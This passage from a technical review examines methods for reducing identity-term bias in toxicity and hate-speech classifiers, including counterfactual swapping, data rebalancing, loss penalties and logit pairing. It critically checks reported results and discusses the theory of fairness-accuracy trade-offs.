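Swapping leaves the words visible and adds copies of the training texts in which a different group appears. This is called counterfactual augmentation. Suppose "gay" appears in 500 comments, 290 of them toxic, and "straight" in 500 others, 50 of them toxic. The toxic shares then change as follows:

| Training text | Toxic share for "gay" | Toxic share for "straight" |
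|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 58% | 10% |
| With swapped copies of all comments | 34% | 34% |
| With swapped copies of harmless comments only | 31% | 7% |

Swapping the two words in every comment makes their toxic shares equal, but both words are still associated with toxicity if only a tenth of all comments are toxic. "Straight" gains a stereotype it didn't have before. Copying only the harmless comments lowers both shares without making them equal.

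Garg, Perot and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they copied all comments and kept the original labels. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.82 for "Some people are gay" and rose from 0.02 to 0.11 for "Some people are straight". The counterfactual gap fell only from 0.140 to 0.127 on harmless forum comments and rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences. Masking and a training penalty called counterfactual logit pairing both reduced the gap far more.

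Gender swapping had looked more promising in 2018. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) trained three kinds of neural network on the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection and on tweets without abuse. They then added copies of the tweets in which a program had swapped male and female words. They measured bias with 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender.

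With two groups of equal size, the false positive equality difference is the gap between their false positive rates, and the false negative equality difference is the gap between their false negative rates.

| Network | Training tweets | ROC-AUC, real tweets | ROC-AUC, templates | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Original | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.263 | 0.305 |
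| Convolutional | With swaps | 0.898 | 0.676 | 0.104 | 0.164 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | Original | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | With swaps | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Recurrent with attention | Original | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Recurrent with attention | With swaps | 0.879 | 0.667 | 0.098 | 0.114 |

The uncorrected GRU flagged harmless sentences about women 25 percentage points more often than the same sentences about men. Swapping reduced this gap to 4 points and lowered ROC-AUC on real tweets by only 0.008. Combining it with word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender stereotypes reduced the gaps to 0.027 and 0.006.

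The classifiers treated men and women more equally, but they were still poor at judging the templates. A ROC-AUC of 0.657 means that a harmless sentence outscored an offensive one about a third of the time. The test is partly responsible, because the networks had learned to detect sexism while the templates contain general insults, such as calling someone a horrible woman, which is abusive but not clearly sexist. When Park and colleagues trained the same networks on the Founta tweets, the gaps were at most about 0.04 without any swapping, so a better dataset made the gaps about as small as the best correction did.

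Garg and colleagues reran these experiments for their survey and got much worse results. For the GRU with swapping and adjusted embeddings, the false negative equality difference was 0.581, compared with Park's 0.006. They also ran tests on the Davidson tweets and concluded that no combination of corrections was best on every dataset.

This doesn't show that gender swapping fails, because the rerun seems to have measured something else. Some of its equality differences are above 1, such as 1.422, which is impossible for a gap between two error rates. Most of the differences are a little under twice the classifier's overall error rate. That would happen if the researchers took the overall rate from one set of texts and the rates for men and women from another set with far fewer errors. The numbers would then mainly reflect how often the classifier was wrong, not how differently it treated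 men and women.

### When a swap changes the right label

Swapped copies normally keep the label of the original, which is a mistake for asymmetric counterfactuals, where the swap changes how toxic the sentence is. For example, "That's so straight" is labelled toxic because "That's so gay" is, and the classifier may then learn that "straight" or "that's so" is toxic. Gender swaps have the same problem, since "Women belong in the kitchen" is an old demand on women and it is debatable whether "Men belong in the kitchen" is equally sexist.

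Some swaps also produce unrealistic text. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a handmade list of Dutch group terms for swapping words in about 28,600 posts. The list leaves out groups such as Sikhs, whom its makers considered irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands. This keeps the copies realistic, but the correction can't be expected to protect Sikhs if people start writing about them.

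Other researchers edit a text so that its label changes, for example by turning "I hate women" into the harmless "I hate pizza", and train on both versions. The pair teaches the classifier that "women" makes the sentence hateful, which is true here but can reinforce the stereotype elsewhere. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that treating identity terms as evidence of hate can lead a classifier to flag people who disclose their identity or report abuse they have faced.

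### Rewriting text to hide its author

AgnoSpeech, a method from August 2026, also removes words, but to stop hate speech classifiers from learning who wrote a text. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection, then took its internal numbers for each tweet by the ten most prolific authors. From these numbers, a simple program identified the right author 88% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most prolific one.

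AgnoSpeech edits the texts in three steps:

1. It removes names, addresses and other personal details.
2. It scores the remaining words by how much they matter to a separate hate speech classifier, and keeps the top 60%.
3. It restores some of the deleted words at random, to make the text more readable.

With all three steps in the faster version, the classifier's F1 score fell only from 89.0% to 88.7% on comments by 25 Reddit users, but from 91.0% to 86.1% on the tweets. The program that guessed authors was still right about 75% of the time on the tweets.

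The closest thing to a bias measure in the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues is how much the false positive rate varies between commenters. On the comments by the 25 Reddit users, the standard deviation of this rate fell from 0.11 to 0.00 after 13 of the 19 edits compared, including some that only removed personal details. This is hard to believe, because a single false positive would normally push the figure above zero. The classifier would have to make no false positives at all on the roughly 230 test comments, although it still misjudged about one in ten.

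The researchers didn't test whether the classifier stereotypes "gay" or "muslim", and even a reliable version of this figure wouldn't show it. The first step could help with stereotyped first names such as "kat", if the program recognises them as names. The second step could make stereotypes about groups worse. If the separate classifier has learned that "gay" is a sign of hate, AgnoSpeech will tend to keep "gay" and delete the harmless words around it.

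## Rebalancing the data and changing the training objective

Masking and replacement hide words that the classifier sometimes needs, such as "women" in "I hate women". Other corrections leave the words in place and change what the classifier learns about them. Researchers can add, remove or reweight training texts, or change the quantity that training minimises.

### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing each over-represented identity term until the term's toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. If a term occurs in $N$ training comments, $T$ of them toxic, and the overall toxic share is $\pi$, the number of texts to add is

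$$n = \frac{T}{\pi} - N$$

"Gay" occurs in about 640 of the 127,820 comments. If 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as in the test set, about 370 of those 640 are toxic and the formula gives roughly 3,200 new texts. It gives 770 for "homosexual", 310 for "queer" and 130 for "muslim". The researchers added 4,620 texts in all, so about two thirds of them were probably added to correct for "gay" alone.

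They balanced each range of comment lengths separately. If all the added texts were long, the network could learn that "gay" is harmless in long texts and still treat it as toxic in a five-word comment.

The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 samples and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless. As a control, they trained other networks with 4,620 random samples from articles.

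| Training text | ROC-AUC, ordinary comments | ROC-AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random article text | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With balanced article text | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The balanced text reduced the false positive equality difference by 29% and hardly changed performance on ordinary comments. Random text didn't help, so the benefit came from the identity terms, not the extra data. The false negative equality difference also fell, so adding only harmless text didn't make the classifier miss toxic comments more unevenly across groups, though the overall miss rate may have risen.

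Badjatiya objected that adding text introduces new skew. If "marriage" occurs in 200 comments, 20 of them toxic, and in 300 of the added non-toxic texts, its toxic share falls from 10% to 4%. The classifier may then score an attack on somebody's marriage too low. Dixon and colleagues wouldn't have detected this, because they measured bias only on their identity terms. The network could also learn that "gay" is harmless only in encyclopaedic prose. That can't have been the whole effect, because the templates include sentences such as "I am gay" and the errors on them still became more even.

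The source of the added text also matters. Garg and colleagues describe a study of misogyny detection that balanced 12 common words for women, again by length. The extra tweets came from the Waseem and Hovy collection, which has serious skews of its own. Balancing by length reduced bias the most, with a small loss of ROC-AUC.

### When balancing raises false positives

Dixon's group kept the overall share of toxic comments close to the original, but Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, changed it drastically. They divided Civil Comments into four groups, according to whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity, and sampled 50,000 comments from each. To help fill the groups, they wrote templates and used a program to paraphrase them. They tested the classifiers on comments in the original proportions.

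| Classifier | Training set | F1 | Harmless identity comments flagged | Other harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 0.78 | 3% | 1% |
| Logistic regression | Balanced | 0.76 | 10% | 6% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Original | 0.78 | 4% | 2% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Balanced | 0.63 | 24% | 20% |

The toxic share of the training text had risen from 8% to 50%. For a well-calibrated classifier, this multiplies the odds of toxicity by

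$$\frac{0.50/0.50}{0.08/0.92} = 11.5$$

so a comment that would have scored 0.10 now scores 0.56. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags it. A threshold of about 0.92 would undo this effect, and the researchers could then have seen whether the balancing had weakened any stereotypes. As it was, the gap between the two groups of harmless comments grew from two percentage points to four in both classifiers.

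Reichert and colleagues also report that ROC-AUC rose, from 0.74 to 0.81 for logistic regression. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, got 0.949 from logistic regression on the same collection. Reichert and colleagues seem to have calculated ROC-AUC from yes-or-no labels instead of scores, so the rise may mean only that the balanced classifiers flagged more comments.

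Weighting the training texts can change the proportions without adding new text. According to Garg and colleagues, Mozafari's group gave each text a weight, which a program chose so that no two-word phrase was strongly associated with one label. This avoids the objection about new words, but it can give a few texts large weights. If 290 of 500 comments with "gay" are toxic, each of the 210 harmless ones needs a weight of about 12 to reduce the toxic share to 10%. The network may then memorise those comments. Mozafari's classifiers became less biased against tweets in African-American English, but the group didn't test the effect on single words.

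### Removing the easy examples

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested corrections that had worked on other language tasks. They used about 86,000 of the Founta tweets, merged "abusive" and "hateful" into "toxic", and fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa. Two of the corrections remove training texts and need no word list.

AFLite trains many simple linear classifiers on different parts of the data and tests each on the rest. It discards the texts that most of them get right, on the theory that a text this easy probably contains a superficial clue. It repeats this until the dataset reaches a chosen size.

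DataMaps tracks the probability a model gives to each text's correct label during training. A text is easy if this probability is consistently high, hard if it is consistently low, and ambiguous if it varies a lot. The researchers trained new classifiers on each group. For both methods, they kept a third of the data, with the same proportion of toxic texts as the full dataset. They also trained on a random third for comparison.

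The LearnedMixin method keeps all the tweets and trains two models together. One is a deliberately biased model that only counts listed words. The other, RoBERTa, reads the whole tweet. If $b$ and $p$ are their predictions for a text $x$, the combined prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

where $g(x)$ is a learned number that sets how much the biased model counts. Suppose it is 1, a tweet contains a swear word, and the biased model gives it a 0.9 probability of being toxic. If RoBERTa is undecided, the combined prediction is also 0.9. For a toxic tweet, the cost is then only 0.11, so RoBERTa has little reason to learn that the swear word is a sign of toxicity. For a harmless tweet, the cost is 2.30, and RoBERTa must find evidence in the rest of the text. After training, the researchers discard the biased model and use RoBERTa alone.

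The last two columns give the percentage of harmless tweets flagged among those with a neutral identity term and those with a swear word.

| Training method | Accuracy | F1 | False positives, identity terms | False positives, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2 | 92.3 | 10.2 | 64.7 |
| LearnedMixin, swear words listed | 89.7 | 85.6 | 14.0 | 43.7 |
| LearnedMixin, identity terms and slurs also listed | 90.4 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 44.6 |
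| Random third | 94.1 | 92.2 | 9.3 | 67.2 |
| AFLite | 93.9 | 91.9 | 11.3 | 68.0 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3 | 92.5 | 7.4 | 64.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5 | 92.6 | 6.3 | 62.0 |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0 | 91.9 | 5.9 | 60.3 |

LearnedMixin cut false positives on swear words by about a third but not those on identity terms, and accuracy fell by around four points. AFLite did no better than picking tweets at random. Training on the hard tweets gave the best result, with fewer false positives on identity terms and slightly higher accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 293 harmless tweets containing identity terms, so the improvement amounts to about 12 tweets.

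A dataset's apparent bias does not reliably predict the bias of a classifier trained on it. The easy tweets had a higher correlation between identity terms and toxicity than the full data (0.077 against 0.045), yet the classifier trained on them flagged the fewest harmless tweets containing those terms. Its F1 score on tweets with identity terms fell from 89.8 to 86.8, so it probably missed more toxic ones.

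Founta is also a poor dataset for testing stereotypes about groups. Zhou and colleagues left out a LearnedMixin variant based on neutral identity terms alone because its biased model reached only 63% accuracy. A model that always answered "harmless" would score about the same, since 54,000 of the 86,000 tweets are harmless. In these tweets, a neutral group name barely predicts the label, so there was little stereotype for the correction to remove.

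### Correcting the labels

The researchers also tested the effect of dialect, using a program that estimated from the wording which tweets were in African-American English. The uncorrected classifier flagged 16.8% of the harmless tweets in this group. AFLite left this figure unchanged. LearnedMixin, with the dialect estimates as its biased input, reduced it to 16.1%, and training on the hard tweets reduced it to 13.7%.

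Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues took the tweets that were labelled toxic and that the program had identified as African-American English, and used GPT-3 to rewrite them in a white American variety. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless and kept its text. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The false positive rate fell to 12.7%, and F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Part of the drop in F1 may not be a real loss in performance, because the test labels contain the same annotation errors that the method tries to correct.

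They also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race. The uncorrected classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African-American authors and 7.2% by white authors. After relabelling, the figures were 10.6% and 6.9%. Training on the hard tweets lowered both rates by about one point and left the gap as wide as before.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, since GPT-3's training data probably contained little African-American English. Another weakness is that the method assumes a sentence is equally toxic in both versions. Garg and colleagues point out that some words are acceptable from a Black speaker but not from others, and neither GPT-3 nor the classifier has information about who wrote a tweet.

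### The rerun of the filtering experiments

Garg and colleagues reran most of these methods for their survey, and all of those they reran seemed to reduce false positives on the Founta dataset. In the survey, "Black-oriented" and "white-oriented" refer to tweets that a program has classified by dialect.

| Training method | False positive rate, white-oriented | False positive rate, Black-oriented |
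|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Random third | 0.017 | 0.058 |
| AFLite | 0.017 | 0.058 |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| LearnedMixin | 0.028 | 0.075 |

The survey's rows for AFLite and the random third match to three decimal places in all four columns. Both show the rate for Black-oriented tweets falling by about half, from 0.115 to 0.058. Two classifiers trained on different tweets are unlikely to match this closely, so someone probably copied a row or evaluated the same model twice. If the match is genuine, choosing tweets with AFLite was no better than choosing them at random. The figures don't support AFLite in either case, and the original study also found no benefit from it.

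Every classifier trained on a third of the data had a lower false positive rate than the one trained on all of it. Zhou's group did not find a general improvement like this. The survey gives no accuracy, F1 or false negative rates for this rerun, so the lower false positive rates may only mean that the classifiers flagged less text.

In the rerun on the Davidson tweets, LearnedMixin raised the false positive rate for Black-oriented tweets from 0.009 to 0.308. In the original study, the rate fell from 0.248 to 0.229, and accuracy rose from 96.4% to 96.5%. Garg and colleagues suggest that the small dataset and its other biases caused the failure.

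The starting rates, 0.009 and 0.248, differ so much that the two teams probably defined "toxic" differently. Zhou and colleagues counted offensive tweets as toxic, which makes 83% of the collection toxic. The uncorrected classifier in the rerun apparently flagged only 1.5% of Black-oriented tweets, which would make sense if the rerun counted only tweets labelled "hate speech" as toxic. The rerun therefore can't refute the original result, but it suggests that LearnedMixin can fail badly when toxic examples are rare. The original result is also weak, because its percentages are consistent with 26 errors in 105 harmless tweets before the correction and 24 after it.

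### Penalising the importance of identity terms

Changing the training objective can target the stereotype more directly. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here $S$ is a list of identity terms, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\phi(w)$ measures how much the word $w$ contributes to a prediction of "hate". Because $\phi(w)$ is squared, the penalty also discourages the classifier from treating the word as a sign that a text is harmless.

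The survey by Garg and colleagues describes $\phi(w)$ as an attention score, but the original calculates it from the classifier's output:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big]$$

where $s$ is the raw score for "hate" minus the raw score for "not hate", and $x \setminus w$ is the text with the word masked. Before each comparison, a language model replaces the words near $w$ with other plausible ones, and the method averages over these versions. It is called Sampling and Occlusion. If masking "Muslims" lowers the score by 2.5, 1.5 and 2.0 in three versions, $\phi$ is 2.0 and the penalty at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.4. If training reduces $\phi$ to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.025.

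Because the penalty is based on an average, the classifier is penalised only if "Muslims" raises the score across many contexts. The word can still raise the score in combination with particular words, such as a comparison to vermin. A simpler version masks the word in its original sentence without sampling, so it also penalises increases that the context justifies.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab and on sentences from Stormfront. They took 25 terms for Gab from the words that a simple classifier weighted most heavily. To measure false positives, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those terms and assumed that none was hate speech. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments. These are the results for Gab, in percent:

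| Correction | F1, original | Articles flagged, original | F1, rerun | Articles flagged, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 22.2 | 60.1 | 29.5 |
| Terms deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 10.2 | 57.8 | 15.7 |
| Masking penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1 | 10.6 | 56.5 | 9.8 |
| Sampling penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 16.8 | 64.2 | 25.4 |
| Sampling penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

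In the original study, the strong sampling penalty prevented as many false positives as deleting the terms, and its F1 score was three points higher. Unlike the penalty, deletion made BERT miss more hate speech. The drop from 22.2% to 9.9% is far larger than the variation between the ten training runs, but the changes in F1 between no correction and the two sampling penalties are not.

The rerun confirms the direction of the effect on Gab but not its size. The weaker sampling penalty reduced the share of flagged articles by about four points, which is less than two standard errors. The masking penalty had a much larger effect but noticeably lowered F1. Its true F1 can't have been above 54.6, given the precision and recall that Purohit and colleagues report.

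On Stormfront, the strong penalty reduced the share of articles flagged from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study, but in the rerun the share rose from 8.1% to 9.1%. F1 changed by less than one point in both studies. BERT had much less bias to remove on Stormfront, which makes the result more sensitive to chance. Purohit and colleagues also tried the penalties on a new set of tweets. F1 rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with sampling and to 69.1 with masking, but they didn't measure bias there.

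The penalty can also move importance onto the wrong words. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average importance before and after the correction. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose, which makes sense because people use such words to dehumanise others. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and "alive" rose 1,013, and both entered the top 20. Neither word is obviously evidence of hate, so the classifier may have replaced some old stereotypes with new ones. The researchers chose the news articles for their identity terms, so the articles are a poor test for new stereotypes about other words.

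### Spreading the attention

Entropy-based attention regularisation, a method from 2022, does use attention. In a transformer, each word's internal representation is partly a weighted mixture of the other words in the text, and the attention weights determine the mixture. If "gay" gives nearly all its weight to itself, its representation hardly reflects the sentence around it. The method measures how widely the weights of word $i$ are spread by their entropy,

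$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$. In a five-word sentence, equal weights have an entropy of 1.61. If one weight is 0.9 and the others are 0.025, the entropy is 0.46. The training objective subtracts a multiple of the average entropy from the ordinary loss, so the model gains by spreading its attention.

Training a classifier to spread its attention more widely applies to every word and needs no list of terms. It could therefore reduce a stereotype about "kat" or "football" that nobody had thought to look for, but it also treats slurs and group names alike. Wide attention doesn't prevent a stereotype, since a later layer can still give "gay" a large influence on the result. A study that uses this method still has to measure false positives separately, because higher attention entropy isn't evidence of lower bias.

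### Pairing the scores of swapped sentences

Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the difference between a sentence and a copy that names another group. Garg, Perot and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x)-g(x')|$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss, $x'$ is the swapped copy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logit $g(x)$ is the raw score before the classifier converts it to a number between 0 and 1. To save time, the program makes one random copy of each text in each round of training.

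The uncorrected classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. The logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty is 7.8 at $\lambda = 1$, twice the ordinary loss of 3.9 for wrongly scoring the first sentence at 0.98. Logits also keep the penalty effective near the ends of the scale, where scores such as 0.98 and 0.999 are almost equal but their logits differ by 3.

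The pairing penalty directly rewards the classifier for equal scores. Adding swapped copies to the training data instead rewards it for matching a label, which it can do while still scoring one group higher. The penalty lowered the score for "Some people are gay" to 0.14 with almost no change in overall ROC-AUC.

Equal scores are wrong for asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay", so Garg, Perot and colleagues also tried a version that applies the penalty only to harmless comments. They reason that most swapped copies of a harmless comment should also be harmless. But this version can't directly correct the opposite bias, where a classifier catches a hateful sentence about one group but misses the same sentence about women.

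Mou and Lee (2024), in *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework*, used the idea in a newer network that uses BERT's embeddings and trained it on about 59,000 texts from five datasets. With pairing, accuracy rose from 0.922 to 0.927, a barely significant increase.

Mou and Lee conclude from this that pairing prevented social bias, but they report no measure of bias, and accuracy isn't one. Their example swap replaces "lesbian" with "homosexual". A classifier that stereotypes both words would already score the two sentences alike, so the penalty would correct almost nothing. Swapping "lesbian" with "straight" would be a better test. Although they call the method logit pairing, they compare probabilities, so their penalty weakens when both scores are close to 0 or 1.

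### Learning to recognise the group as well

In multi-task learning, one network learns several jobs at once. Vaidya and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict whether a comment is toxic and which of nine identities it mentions. They hoped that a separate task for recognising "gay" would stop the network from confusing the word with toxicity. The loss is

$$L = \sum_n \beta_n\Big[\alpha J(\hat{y}_n,y_n) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{9}J(\hat{y}^k_n,y^k_n)\Big]$$

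where $y_n$ is the toxicity label of comment $n$ and $y^k_n$ records whether the comment mentions identity $k$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.6. They used all 1.8 million Civil Comments, but only about 405,000 had identity labels, so another network predicted the rest.

Compared with the best single-task network on each measure, the method raised the combined bias score from 0.9325 to 0.9407, overall ROC-AUC from 0.9697 to 0.9709, and F1 from 0.66 to 0.71. On these figures, it both reduced bias and improved performance.

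The second task may not deserve the credit. The weight $\beta_n$ is 3 for harmless comments that mention an identity and 1 for all others. In the data, 19.7% of comments that mention Black people are toxic. Counting each harmless one three times gives

$$\frac{19.7}{19.7 + 3 \times 80.3} \approx 7.6\%$$

which is close to the 8% for all comments. The weights therefore do much the same job as Dixon's added text. Vaidya and colleagues don't report a single-task network with these weights, so nobody can tell how much the identity task contributed. Predicting identities doesn't stop a network from using them in its toxicity score, since both tasks share nearly all of its layers.

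The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper reports that subgroup AUC rose by 3–5% for gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people, and BPSN AUC by 5–7%, but the combined bias score rose by only 0.008. Gains that large should have raised it more.

Adversarial training takes the opposite approach. A second program is trained to predict an attribute from the network's internal numbers, and the network's loss is lower when the prediction is wrong. Garg and colleagues describe an experiment that used adversarial training to hide dialect in the Founta tweets. False positives fell and macro F1 rose, though Zhou and colleagues call the improvements in fairness small. Hiding the group completely would create the same difficulty as masking.

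### Use with large language models

The newest of these experiments dates from 2024, and none used a large language model as the classifier. An operator who prompts a hosted model to classify comments cannot change its training loss. Someone who fine-tunes an open model could use any of these methods, but a few thousand balanced examples may not remove the associations the model learned in earlier training.

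The choice of method should also depend on which errors the classifier makes. In the November 2026 audit, the clearest bias of Hy4 and DeepSeek was that they missed hateful sentences about women. Adding harmless text about women to the training data could make this worse. Logit pairing on hateful sentences seems more suitable, because it penalises the model for scoring a sentence about women lower than the same sentence about Muslims. Training could also equalise the scores by lowering the score of the sentence about Muslims, so a test would have to report how many hateful sentences about each group the model misses before and after training.

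## When reducing bias costs accuracy

Some corrections lowered accuracy, some left it unchanged, and a few appeared to raise it. The results differ partly because overall accuracy can hide a large change on the few comments that contain a listed word. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 comments in a test set contain one, and a correction meant to improve the classifier on those 500 instead lowers its accuracy on them from 90% to 80%. This doubles the errors on those comments from 50 to 100, but overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Retraining the same network can change its accuracy by about as much, so a researcher could honestly report "no significant loss".

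Dilution can hide a gain in the same way. This is partly why corrections look more effective on Wiki Madlibs, where every sentence contains an identity term, than on ordinary comments. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting errors on the affected texts separately. With 500 such comments, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% is more than four standard errors, which is easy to detect.

### What replacement takes away

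Replacing words can only remove information from a text. If $g$ is the replacement program and $f$ a classifier that works on its output, then $f(g(x))$ is itself a classifier of the original text $x$. It can't beat the best of all such classifiers:

$$\min_f R(f \circ g) \;\ge\; \min_h R(h)$$

Here $R$ is the error rate on new texts from the same source, and $h$ ranges over every possible classifier of the unedited text. The same holds for masking and deletion.

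The loss can be zero. Suppose a program merges two kinds of text, with 100 examples of each:

| Merged texts | Hateful examples | Fewest errors before merging | Fewest errors after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate women" and "I hate pizza" | 90 and 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Neutral sentences about two groups | 5 and 20 | 25 | 25 |

In the second row, the best label is "harmless" for both kinds of text, so merging them doesn't reduce accuracy. It may still lower ROC-AUC, because the classifier can no longer rank the second kind above the first. In the first row, the best labels differ, so merging makes 80 more errors unavoidable.

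This limit applies to the best possible classifier, but a real one learns from limited data. If "Tamilian" occurs in three training comments and two are toxic, a classifier has very little evidence about the word. Replacing it with "person" lets the classifier learn from thousands of comments. The lexical database provides the information that the two words are related, which the labelled text lacks. Any accuracy gained this way should shrink as the training set grows, so varying the amount of training text could reveal it.

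Chance can also produce a gain, especially when researchers try many variants and highlight the best. If ten variants are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.003, the highest average will typically be about 0.005 too high.

The remaining explanation is that the test set differs from the training set. Badjatiya and colleagues measured their gain in ROC-AUC on Wiki Madlibs, a set of comments built from templates, where treating the terms differently only causes errors. The gain therefore doesn't contradict the information argument. How useful it is to an operator depends on whether the comments they receive are more like the templates or the training data.

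### The theory of the trade-off

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out how much performance an ideal classifier must give up to treat groups alike. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that text $x$ is hateful. Without a fairness requirement, the ideal classifier flags $x$ if $\eta(x)$ exceeds a threshold $c$, which is 0.5 if both kinds of error are equally bad. With one, it flags $x$ if

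$$\eta(x) - c - \lambda\,(\bar\eta(x) - \bar c) > 0$$

where $\bar\eta(x)$ is the probability that the text concerns a particular group, $\bar c$ is a second threshold and $\lambda$ sets the weight of fairness. If the program knows which group a text concerns, this amounts to a separate threshold for each group.

The formula is for demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of texts about each group. That is a poor goal for hate speech detection. If 30% of a forum's posts about Muslims are hateful and 5% of its posts about Christians are, a classifier can flag equal shares only by making mistakes. Equal opportunity suits the task better because it requires a classifier to catch the same share of the hateful texts about each group. Menon and Williamson derive a similar rule for equal opportunity.

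They call the smallest possible loss at each level of fairness the fairness frontier. The loss never falls as the requirement gets stricter, because every classifier that meets a strict requirement also meets a looser one. It stays at zero up to the level of fairness that the unconstrained ideal classifier already has. Beyond that point, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\eta(x)-c| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the decision on } x \text{ changes}\}\,\big]$$

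if the classifier makes no random choices. Changing borderline decisions is therefore cheap. If a comment has a 55% chance of being hateful, reversing the ideal decision adds 0.10 expected errors. At 95%, it adds 0.90. Fairness costs most when the group and the label are closely linked, as "gay" and toxicity are in the Wikipedia comments.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate this limit for two groups from probabilities alone, without the texts. For equal opportunity, the thresholds are

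$$t_1 = \frac{1}{2-\lambda/\pi_1} \qquad t_0 = \frac{1}{2+\lambda/\pi_0}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of all texts that are hateful and concern each group. Group 1 is the one whose hateful texts the classifier catches more often. Suppose 20% of posts are hateful and about other groups, 10% are hateful and about women, and $\lambda$ is 0.04. The thresholds are then 0.56 for the other groups and 0.42 for women. An operator could use such thresholds to catch more hate against women without retraining, but would need well-calibrated probabilities and a way to recognise the group, which masking hides.

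The estimates of Sharma and colleagues assume that the probability of a text being hateful varies continuously between 0 and 1. Using the share of annotators who called the text hateful as this probability would violate that assumption, because three annotators can produce only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Correcting a stereotype need not reduce accuracy. The frontier limits the best possible classifier, and one that flags "I am a gay man" is well short of it, so it can become both fairer and more accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, argues that a trade-off is inevitable if nobody can raise accuracy for the worst-off group, but notes that researchers on several tasks have raised accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or allowing for bias in the data they had.

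### When the labels are biased

The theory assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose 200 comments about gay people are all harmless, but annotators wrongly labelled 60 of them hateful. A classifier that has learned the annotators' stereotype flags those 60, and a corrected one flags none. Measured against the annotators' labels, the first is 100% accurate and the second 70%. Measured against the correct labels, the scores are reversed.

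Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether fairness still reduces accuracy when the labels are unbiased. They used simulation because nobody has unbiased labels for real data. In one experiment they took COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida, treated its reoffending labels as correct, and added bias of a known strength. They then trained several classifiers on the biased labels and measured their accuracy on both the biased and the original labels. Fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the biased labels, but they were more accurate on the original ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

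The result depends on the researchers' stated assumption that the correct labels are unrelated to group membership. When they dropped this assumption, fairness lowered accuracy even on the unbiased labels when label bias was weak, and raised accuracy only when label bias was strong. A reviewer quoted on NeurIPS's page for *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. Wick and colleagues don't dispute the earlier theory, but think it applies to different labels.

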